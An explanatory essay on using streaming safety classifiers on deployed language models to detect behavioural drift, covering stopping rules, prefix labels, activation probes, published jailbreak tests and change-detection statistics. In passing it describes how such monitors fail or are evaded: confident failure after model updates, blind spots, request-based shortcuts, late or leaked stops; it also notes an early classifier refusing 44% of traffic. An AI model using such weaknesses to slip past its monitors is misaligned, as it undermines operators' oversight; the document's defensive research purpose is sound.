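# Streaming classifiers as drift detectors in layered defences for deployed language models

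## What drift is, and why a classifier on a model's replies might reveal it

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A deployed language model is one that an organisation has put into service for customers, employees or the general public to use. Organisations usually add software to keep the model's harmful replies from reaching anyone. One example is a streaming classifier, a second model that scores a reply token by token while the first is still writing it. When the score passes a set limit, the system cuts the reply off.

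Engineers designed streaming classifiers to stop bad replies. But the classifiers on a busy service score every reply, perhaps millions a day, and an operator who keeps the scores has a long record of how the model has behaved. If the model begins to answer the same kinds of request differently, which is called behavioural drift, the scores may shift. Researchers have done far less to test whether the scores shift reliably, and early enough to be useful, than to test whether a classifier can stop a bad reply.

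### How a released model changes

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next, and they stay the same after release until somebody replaces them. But the model's replies also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), the servers that run the calculation, and any tools and documents the model can use. A change to any of these can change the replies.

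Replacing the weights is the obvious case, and providers often do it without changing the product's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 in simulated conversations with troubled or conspiracy-minded users. When they repeated the test two months later under the same model name, its behaviour had reversed. The study was small (56 conversations in its main comparison), and an outsider cannot tell from this result whether the company swapped the model or edited its instructions.

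Businesses also change a model's weights themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own material. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews experiments in which fine-tuning caused unexpected problems. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. In another, training on harmless data undid some of a model's safety training.

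An edited system prompt can cause drift without any training. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added an instruction to reduce verbosity. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the models' code worse, and the company removed it four days later. Serving faults can cause drift even when the weights and prompt are both correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration on some of its servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Xie's *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds other sources of drift: the tools a model can call, the policy that governs its refusals, and the retrieval system, which looks up documents and adds them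 to the model's input.

### Changes that an operator can confuse

Suppose a hardware chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about its products. A streaming classifier scores every reply for dangerous advice, and at the end of each week the operator checks the flag rate, the share of replies the classifier marks as unsafe.

Behavioural drift is a change in how a model replies to the same kinds of request. For example, an operator edits a chatbot's system prompt to make it friendlier. Customers still ask whether they can use bleach together with an acidic limescale remover. The chatbot used to warn them not to, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, but now it quite often tells them to go ahead.

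Some weeks later, a video about home-made drain cleaner spreads online, and ten times as many customers ask about mixing chemicals. The chatbot hasn't changed, and it handles each question as well or as badly as before. This is traffic shift, in which the chatbot gives more dangerous replies only because it gets more of the questions it sometimes answers dangerously.

Then the chain starts to stock a wasp spray with a name like Kill Zone. Customers ask their usual questions about wasps and the chatbot gives its usual sound advice, but the name was not in the classifier's training data, so the classifier marks the replies as unsafe. This is classifier degradation, a change in the classifier's own error rates. The flag rate goes up in all three weeks.

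Degradation can also leave very little trace. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. They then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update to the underlying model. A disturbance reported as 2% lowered the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so an operator who watched confidence alone would have had little reason to worry. The disturbance was artificial, though, and the researchers caution that real updates may behave differently. It may also have been larger than 2% suggests. Under the paper's printed formula for Gaussian noise, a setting of 0.02 in 896 dimensions produces a disturbance about 0.6 times the length of the embedding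 (0.02 × √896), which is a drastic change. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can fail while still looking confident, but it gives little indication of how often an ordinary update would cause this.

Researchers on data streams named most of these changes long before chatbots, but they did not fully agree on the terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" for any change over time in P(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers y, and notes that others prefer "dataset shift" or "concept shift". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines its terms more narrowly. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of answer to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Under prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes, P(Y), change but the distribution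 of inputs within each class does not. "Concept shift" refers only to changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Traffic shift closely resembles an example in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), in which a business makes predictions about its customers while their demographics change.

Applying these terms to a chatbot takes some care because there are two models, the chatbot and the classifier. Xie treats each of the chatbot's replies as a random draw from a distribution Q that depends on the prompt and everything before it. Traffic shift changes the prompts, and behavioural drift changes Q. For the classifier, the input X is the chatbot's reply, and Y is whether that reply is unsafe. When the chatbot drifts, the classifier's inputs change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* notes that the older literature commonly calls this "virtual" drift. The name suits a field concerned mainly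 with whether a predictor still predicts well, but an operator who wants to know whether the chatbot has changed needs to detect virtual drift.

Some authors also use "drift" for change within a single session. Kirgis and colleagues graded each of the 20 turns in their conversations and found that ChatGPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help started high and peaked at the fourth turn. *SafetyDrift* (2026) follows AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and puts the probability of passing from a mildly risky state to a violation at about 12% for Claude Sonnet, in runs that averaged fewer than eight steps. Drift within a session starts afresh with every user and can be detected without knowing what the model did last month. The main subject here is drift across weeks, which is detected by comparing the model's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

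### Error rates when unsafe replies are rare

A classifier's true-positive rate is the share of unsafe replies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe replies it flags. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe. A high true-positive rate does not guarantee high precision, though people often assume it does.

Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is unsafe, that the classifier flags 90% of the unsafe replies, and that it also flags 0.5% of the safe ones. Those sound like good figures. Out of a million replies, 1,000 are unsafe, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which comes to 4,995. The total is 5,895 flags, of which 900 are right, so precision is about 15%. More than five flags in six are mistakes. With p for the share of replies that are unsafe, the general formula is

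precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. A classifier that caught every unsafe reply would barely do better, at 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise precision to 64%. With p this small, the safe replies so outnumber the unsafe ones that the false-positive rate governs almost everything. That matters a good deal to a designer whose classifier stops replies, since every false positive is a customer whose harmless answer breaks off in the middle.

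### Two uses for one score

An operator can act on a score immediately by stopping the reply, or store it and look at it alongside all the others. Xie describes the second use as a change of question, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" An operator can use the same score for both, but the two uses have different requirements.

The classifier stops a reply only if its score reaches a set limit, so scores below the limit have no effect. A running record of scores can use the low ones too. Suppose the limit is 0.90, and replies about cleaning products averaged 0.30 in March and 0.45 in June. The classifier may not have stopped any more replies in June than in March, but the higher average shows that something has changed.

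The record is also useful even when some individual verdicts are wrong. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies this month and 0.5% next month, the mistakes form a fairly steady background, and a large enough change will stand out against it. Kaplan makes a version of this argument about AI judges, which are models that grade another model's answers to test questions. If a judge's biases stay the same, they cancel in a before-and-after comparison, so a biased judge can still detect a change unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots.

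The argument applies less well to streaming classifiers. Kaplan's test questions stay the same, but live customers' questions change over time, which can shift the scores even if the model hasn't changed. Streaming classifiers also have large blind spots. A classifier for dangerous advice scores only dangerous advice, so its record could stay flat while the hardware chain's chatbot started misquoting the returns policy to everybody or scattering Thai characters through its answers.

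Counting the chatbot's mistakes directly would be much simpler, but it requires labels, meaning trustworthy verdicts on which replies were unsafe, and labels rarely arrive in time. Much of the older work assumes that they do. According to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), most drift detectors monitor the sequence of a classifier's right and wrong predictions, which requires knowing which were right. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) says that production systems rarely satisfy the assumption that labels arrive promptly. In some fields the labels do arrive, but late. A lender, for example, eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) addresses this situation and treats a change in the inputs as an early sign of trouble before the labels arrive.

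With a chatbot, there is often no later event that shows whether the classifier was right, so somebody has to read the reply and label it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, quote a description of such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Reading only the flagged replies takes less work and lets the operator estimate precision, but it doesn't reveal the unsafe replies that the classifier missed.

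So the record of scores has to serve as an imperfect substitute for the labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive. Leong's alarms respond to a change in the distribution of scores, and Leong avoids claiming that they detect a loss of accuracy.

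### One layer among several

Few operators would want to rely on a streaming classifier alone. Defence in depth is the practice of stacking several safeguards so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. A nuclear plant, for example, needs surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the idea with the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only where the holes line up. For a chatbot, the slices might be the model's own trained refusals, a filter on requests, the streaming classifier and a human reviewer. If failures were independent, which is a strong assumption, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion.

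Drift matters in a layered defence because a layer can develop new weaknesses after it has been inspected. If an update weakens the model's refusals, the streaming classifier may catch some of the harmful replies that get through. The operator may also learn from the classifier's record that refusals have weakened, which a safeguard that only blocks individual replies would not reveal.

The subject draws on three fields that developed separately. The classifiers come from content moderation, which judges one comment or reply at a time. Change detection is a branch of statistics that Xie traces to E. S. Page's 1954 work on continuous inspection. It studies how quickly an observer can notice a shift in a stream of numbers without too often raising the alarm when nothing has changed. The reasoning about stacked safeguards comes from reliability engineering. The fields' vocabularies overlap confusingly,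 especially for mistaken warnings. A false positive is a safe reply that the classifier flags, whereas a false alarm is a drift alarm raised when nothing has changed. The classifier in the worked example could produce its 4,995 false positives per million replies, month after month, without causing a false alarm.

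## How streaming classifiers score a reply, and how they do in tests

A streaming classifier judges a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. The customer can read along without waiting for the whole reply to be checked, but the classifier has to judge from incomplete text. A classifier that runs at the end can use the full text, but by then the customer has usually read it, unless the system holds the reply back.

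### How a reply gets its scores

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a fairly typical design. Their classifier is a small language model without the part that writes text. In place of that part is a simple formula that converts the model's internal state after each token into a probability. The classifier takes in the customer's request first and then the reply, one token at a time, as the chatbot produces it. After token t its output is

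p_t = P(unsafe | request, reply up to and including token t)

A streaming classifier scores the reply and not the request, but the request affects the reply's scores. For example, "Yes, that's fine" is harmless after a question about returning a paint roller but dangerous after one about mixing bleach with limescale remover.

The classifier works from left to right and keeps its earlier calculations, so each new token needs only one more step. It scores one token while the chatbot is producing the next, and it slows the reply only if its step takes longer than the chatbot's. Lenin and colleagues ran 64 replies at once on a single Nvidia H100 chip and measured 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply.

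An operator could instead take an ordinary classifier, trained on whole replies, and rerun it as the reply grows. This takes a lot of computation, because the classifier rereads everything each time, and it is also inaccurate. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a classifier with seven billion weights on whole replies and tested it on unfinished ones. On whole replies, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. When it ran after every token, it wrongly flagged about 37%, even with a stopping rule tuned on separate data. Their own streaming classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, learned from unfinished text and wrongly flagged about 2%. These results come from the developers' own dataset, but the gap is large enough that it seems safe to conclude that ordinary classifiers are less accurate on unfinished text.

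### Stopping rules

The system still needs a rule for turning a series of probabilities into a decision. The simplest rule is to stop the reply as soon as any score reaches a set limit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the classifier that Anthropic developed to guard its Claude models. Its weakness is that one odd word can end a harmless reply.

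HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply at the first token where either of two conditions holds:

- p_t is at least 0.975, or
- p_t and the score just before it are both at least 0.70.

Suppose a customer of the hardware chain asks the chatbot how to make an acidic limescale remover work faster, and it begins a very bad answer. The scores below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | To | kill | limescale | faster | add | bleach | to | it |
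|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The score jumps to 0.81 at "kill" and drops again at "limescale". The reply continues because the scores on either side of 0.81 are not above 0.70. "Bleach" scores 0.74, but the word before it scored only 0.58. The second "to" scores 0.88, so two scores in a row are now above 0.70. This meets the second condition, and the system stops the reply. The customer never sees the final word, which would have met the first condition by itself, but has already read "To kill limescale faster, add bleach".

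A single limit of 0.70 would have stopped this reply at "kill", but it would also have stopped a harmless reply about killing limescale with vinegar. Raising that limit to 0.975 would have let both replies run to the end, including the bad one.

Other designs make the trade differently. Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team, requires two bad tokens in a row, and HaloGuard's second condition follows this rule. The Streaming Content Monitor counts harmful tokens anywhere in the reply and stops at the k-th. With a limit of 0.70 per token and k = 2, it would have counted "kill" as the first harmful token and stopped the example at "bleach". As Li and colleagues raised k, the precision of the verdicts rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, and recall (the true-positive rate) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service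 and a larger one for customer support.

Rules that wait for a long run of high scores can miss harmful replies that are very short. If a customer asks whether two products are safe to mix, "Yes" may be the whole answer. HaloGuard's first condition is meant to catch such cases. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 lacks that condition and stops a reply only after three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, so it can't flag a reply of one or two tokens, however harmful. Few benchmarks (fixed sets of labelled test cases) contain many replies that short, so the problem would barely affect an overall score.

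### Labels for unfinished text

People who label training data usually give one verdict per reply, but a streaming classifier needs one for every prefix (the reply up to a given token). Developers have found several ways to get these verdicts.

Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the whole reply, so if a reply turns dangerous in its fifth sentence, its first word counts as harmful too. From these labels, the classifier learns roughly how often replies that begin a given way turn out to be harmful. This is a forecast, as Sharma and colleagues intended, and it is weakest at the start, when there is hardly any reply to base it on. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of labelling marks words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe reply contains them. That is true of any single example, but the classifier doesn't learn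 that "The" is dangerous, because the word also opens many harmless replies.

They also adjusted the training to match how the classifier would be used. A system can't resume a reply once it has stopped it, so the highest score so far determines whether the reply is stopped. Training can be unstable if it uses this maximum from the start, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each reply. They therefore started with the separate score at each token and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

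The Qwen team tried to find the token at which an unsafe reply becomes unsafe. For each prefix of the reply, several language models wrote possible continuations, and a classifier for whole replies judged the results. If at least 85% were judged unsafe or controversial, the prefix became a candidate. Some models can write something harmful after an innocent opening, so another model then judged the prefix alone. The first token flagged in both steps marked the start of the harm, and every token from there on got the reply's unsafe or controversial label. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotators in pilot experiments.

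Kavumba and colleagues use continuations too, in a classifier called StreamGuard, but they don't look for a starting point. Four models each write four continuations of a prefix, a safety classifier scores all sixteen, and the average becomes the training target:

target = (1/M) × Σ (harm score of continuation m), with M = 16

A prefix whose continuations average 0.6 gets a target of 0.6. StreamGuard can therefore stop a reply before anything explicitly harmful appears, which is its main appeal. But the forecast depends on the four models that wrote the continuations, and a more cautious chatbot might have finished many of the same replies safely.

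HaloGuard 2.0 is trained on replies with a marked harm onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. Tokens before the onset count as safe and the rest count as unsafe. Errors within 16 tokens of the onset weigh five times as much as others in the first round of training and three times as much in the second, so that the classifier learns when to act. The developers marked the onset for the first round by having a judge model quote the first unsafe passage and then finding the quotation in the text. For the second, they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, which made the onset exact.

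Li and colleagues used a cruder method for the Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labelled each sentence, and a program marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives of every harmful sentence as harmful. In "Mix the bleach with the remover in a bucket", "bucket" would count as harmful but "with" would not. They had first tried two more sophisticated methods and judged the results worse. To compensate for the rough labels, they trained the classifier on whole replies at the same time and penalised it when its label for a whole reply conflicted with its labels for the tokens. Without this penalty, one version's overall score fell from about 98 to 93 out of 100.

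### Probes on the model's own activations

All the classifiers above are separate models that read text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) add a classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Their linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

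The probe learns from labels on whole exchanges (a request together with its reply), so it can score a harmless opening too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5.

Their solution is to make some tokens count for more than others. First they average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike has little effect. Raw scores are the totals before conversion to probabilities, and a negative one means "probably harmless". If z_t is the average at token t, the weight of that token in training is

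w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where the sum runs over all the averaged positions s in the exchange, and τ is a setting that they fixed at 1. Suppose z is −4 during the harmless opening and 3 once the harm begins. A token in the harmful part then weighs e^7, or about 1,100 times, as much as a token in the opening. The probe can call the opening harmless with practically no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless to the end, by contrast, a confident high score attracts most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a streaming system, in which a single high score can cut off everything that follows.

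In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a single stored number. In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get round the safeguards, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attempts, and combining them reduced it most.

Probes have a serious drawback as drift detectors because, as Kavumba and colleagues point out, each is tied to one version of the guarded model. When a provider replaces the model's weights, the activations change and the old probe may no longer work. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment with disturbed embeddings shows that such a classifier can fail badly while its scores still look confident. If the provider trains a new probe for the new model, the scores before and after the update come from different probes, which makes them hard to compare just when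 an operator would most like to.

### Two errors that streaming adds

Lenin and colleagues identify two errors that streaming adds to ordinary false positives and misses. The classifier can stop a reply that would have stayed safe, and it can stop a harmful one after the customer has seen the harmful part.

A streaming classifier can wrongly flag a safe reply at every step, whereas a classifier that reads whole replies has only one chance to do so. *SentGuard* (2026), which introduces a sentence-by-sentence classifier, therefore counts a safe reply as a false positive if the classifier flags it at any point. Suppose each token of a safe reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a stop. A 500-token reply then has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%, of being wrongly stopped. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, but longer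 replies still give the classifier more opportunities to make a mistake.

The flag rate therefore depends partly on the length of replies. On the same assumptions, a 250-token reply has a 2.5% chance of being wrongly stopped. An instruction to be less verbose, like the one Anthropic added in April 2026, could lower the flag rate by making replies shorter, and an operator could mistake this change in behaviour for an improvement in safety.

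The second error concerns timing, which most benchmark scores don't measure. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, compares several streaming classifiers by counting a reply as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point, so a flag on the last token scores the same as a flag on the first.

The Qwen team tested how promptly Qwen3Guard-Stream flags harm. Human annotators marked the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 replies, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. The task was harder when the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the classifier then detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

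Kavumba and colleagues ran the largest released version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 replies and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The flag was on time in 89.9% of replies, late in 2.2% and missing in 7.9%. Their own StreamGuard did somewhat better, with 92.6% on time, 2.5% late and 4.9% missing. They were testing a rival's product, but their results for it are close to the Qwen team's own, which makes those results more credible.

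The test is easier than these figures suggest. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the replies, so harm appears late in few of them. All 813 replies are also unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every reply at its first token would be on time in 100% of cases.

In the Streaming Content Monitor's best-known result, Li and colleagues report a macro F1 above 95 after the classifier had seen an average of 18% of the tokens in harmful replies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), usually multiplied by 100. Macro F1 is the average of several F1 scores, here one for harmful replies and one for harmless ones. Stopping a harmful reply at 18% leaves the customer with much less of it to read. But this result also needs careful interpretation, because the harmful words in this dataset are spread fairly evenly through the replies, so the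 first 18% will often contain some of them.

Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing what a customer would have seen. They took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Their system, which has one classifier for requests and a streaming one for replies, blocked 96.70% of the attempts. When the streaming classifier blocked a reply, they cut it off at the token where the score crossed the limit. A language model then compared the shortened replies with an unguarded model's answers and judged 117 of the shortened replies to be harmful.

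The paper reports that the streaming classifier acted too late in 1.17% of attempts (117 of 10,000). The request classifier had blocked some of those attempts before there was any reply, so the rate among replies that the streaming classifier stopped must be higher. If it had stopped 2,000 replies, for example, the rate would be nearly 6%. The 1.17% figure is still a fair description of the whole system.

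A correct verdict also has to reach the server in time. While outside testers were attacking an earlier version of the system, Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let some testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. Lenin and colleagues recommend that operators who can't accept any leakage hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it, which brings back a little of the delay that streaming was meant to remove.

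### Refusals and cost on live traffic

Few developers publish figures from live services. Anthropic has published them for both generations of its classifiers, and all the figures here come from Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 system on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers, a net increase of about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The earlier version that the outside testers attacked was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

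Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 system in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without affecting it. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe scored every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

They compare this with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own table of results shows a smaller improvement. Their rebuilt version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final one. So the probe doesn't account for most of the fall from 0.38%. Its clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. The final system needs 3.5% as much as the previous generation. That percentage is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the computation needed to run Claude.

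The 0.05% flag rate doesn't show how many flags were correct or how much harmful content the classifier missed. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, so harmless customers would rarely be affected.

Flags are only a small part of the record for drift detection. A million exchanges produce about 500 flags, about 55,000 referrals to the larger classifier, and a million sets of probe scores.

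### Classifiers that judge the request

A classifier that sees both the request and the reply can do well in tests while paying little attention to the reply. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in their own work, in the first-round version of HaloGuard 2.0. (The earlier product called HaloGuard 1.0 is a separate classifier that only ever checks requests.)

They trace it to the training data. The first round used 478,532 replies, of which 144,721 were unsafe, and only 3,122 of the unsafe ones, about 2%, contained any safe text before the harm began. A classifier trained on data like this can label most replies correctly by learning which requests tend to lead to harmful ones, so the training does little to teach it to recognise harm that starts partway through a reply.

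To test for the shortcut, they built 332 matched pairs, each with one request and two replies. One reply turned harmful partway through, while the other stayed safe. A classifier handled a pair correctly if it flagged only the harmful reply. The first-round version did this in 13.9% of pairs, flagged both replies in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. Tossing a coin for each reply would have got 25% of the pairs right.

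The classifier evidently used the reply to some extent, though not nearly enough. Lenin and colleagues argue that it must have based its verdicts on the request, because it never flagged the safe reply alone, and a classifier that read the replies would sometimes get a pair backwards. The argument doesn't quite work, because a classifier that ignored the replies completely should have flagged the wrong one in about half of the pairs where the two verdicts differed. The percentages imply about 46 such pairs, and the classifier flagged the right reply in all of them.

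Their other evidence is more convincing. On the harmful replies, the classifier's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of the false positives on the benchmarks came within the first three tokens. That version's average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe replies it flagged and 0.24 for those it didn't. One token of a reply can hardly explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from the request.

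To correct the shortcut, they trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more replies, pairing each safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same request. About half of the unsafe replies began with safe text. They then averaged the copy's weights with the original's and released the result. Macro F1, here the average F1 across six benchmarks, rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The biggest gains came on the two benchmarks with the most safe replies to alarming requests, where a classifier that judges the request should do worst.

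These are the developers' own figures, and they are probably somewhat flattering. Lenin and colleagues chose the stopping rule's two limits, 0.975 and 0.70, by trying combinations on the six benchmarks. When they chose the limits on half of each benchmark and scored the other half, macro F1 was still 83.3, so this inflated the scores little. But they also designed the new training data around mistakes the classifier had made on the same benchmarks. They kept the benchmark replies out of that data, but the classifier still got extra training on the kinds of replies the benchmarks test. It still misses 30.1% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest, one of the six.

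The matched-pair score can also overstate how well a classifier works. In an early attempt at the correction, the safe and unsafe texts in each pair came from different language models. The pair score rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the benchmark score rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the classifier had partly learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart. They later took both texts from the same model.

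The released version probably still has some of this tendency, too. In an earlier round, the corrected copy detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through a reply, while an equal average of that copy and the original detected 47.6%. The developers kept the averaging, which scored higher on the benchmarks (a macro F1 of 81.0 against 76.3). That may well be the right choice for a product, but it reduces the classifier's ability to detect harm that develops during a reply.

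A classifier that takes the shortcut of judging the request is nearly useless for detecting drift, because its scores track what users ask and the operator wants to know how the model replies. At the hardware chain, the scores would stay flat when the chatbot drifted into recommending bleach with limescale remover, but would jump when the drain-cleaner video changed what users asked.

On the matched pairs, the first-round classifier would flag 45.8% of replies from a chatbot that gave the safe reply to all 332 requests, and about 60% from one that gave the harmful reply every time. A perfect classifier's flag rate would rise from 0% to 100%, so the rise of about 14 percentage points is roughly a seventh of the ideal. If the chatbot gave the harmful reply to only one request in ten, the flag rate would rise by about 1.4 points, which an ordinary week's variation in customers' questions could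 hide.

A classifier that never sees the request is less able to base its score on what the user asked. The streaming classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system read only the reply, although replies often repeat part of the question. The 2026 system judges the request and reply together, because some replies look harmless without the request. When Anthropic paid people to attack both systems, they found 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the old one and 0.009 in a version of the new one that used only the combined classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues' combined classifier also checks the request by itself before the reply begins. In the tested version, it was their existing request classifier, which they found worked well on whole exchanges without special training. Its flags therefore reflect both what users ask and what the model writes, which makes them harder to interpret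 as a sign of drift. An operator who wanted better protection and a clearer sign of drift could score a sample of replies a second time without the request and keep those scores separately.

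## The statistics of detecting a change in a stream of scores

An operator needs a rule for when a change in scores should raise the alarm. One rule is to compare each hour's scores with a reference window, a set of scores from a period the operator regards as normal, and raise the alarm if the difference is statistically significant. This works for a single comparison, but repeating it every hour on a continuous service gives false alarms throughout the week.

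### Checking the dashboard every hour

A significance test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large when nothing has changed. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant, so a test on an unchanged chatbot raises a false alarm one time in 20. Suppose the hardware chain's operator tests each hour's replies while the chatbot and its customers stay the same. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Over a week of 168 tests, the operator should expect about eight false alarms.

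The operator could instead add each hour's replies to a running total and test that. False alarms then build up more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives figures that Armitage and colleagues worked out in 1969 for equally spaced tests. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5% with one test to 14.2% after five, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

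With repeated checking, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%, because a random difference, measured in standard errors, will cross any fixed limit given enough time. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) discusses this problem in A/B testing, where a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to find out which does better. The paper reproduces a commercial dashboard from a test in which both versions were the same page. The line on the dashboard still crosses the 95% mark at one point, and anyone watching could have stopped the test there and announced a winner.

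Medical researchers have the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends, and they solve it with a stricter significance threshold at each look. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks raise a 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. But the researchers have to plan the looks in advance, and a chatbot service may run for years with no planned end.

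Some companies skip the p-value and set a fixed limit on a measure of how much current data differ from reference data. The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e) over bins of the data, where a and e are the shares of current and reference data in each bin. A standard rule is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 daily checks on data with no drift, and with 50 records a day this rule raised a false alarm every day. The limit doesn't depend on sample size, and a batch of 50 will often exceed it by chance.

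### False-alarm time and detection delay

For a service with no end date, statisticians usually ask how often a detector raises false alarms. They describe the detector by its average time to a false alarm, written γ and counted here in replies, and its average detection delay, the number of replies between a change and the alarm. A more sensitive detector has a shorter delay but more frequent false alarms.

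Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, review how far a good method can improve both. For large γ, the shortest possible delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the average value, after the change, of ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)). Here f₀(x) is the probability of score x before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. D is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much evidence of the change an average reply provides.

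The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so operators can make false alarms much rarer with a modest increase in delay. Raising γ from a million replies to a billion makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but lengthens the delay by only half, since ln γ goes from 13.8 to 20.7. The delay is also inversely proportional to D. If each reply carries a hundredth of the evidence, the delay is a hundred times as long, and no choice of test can avoid this.

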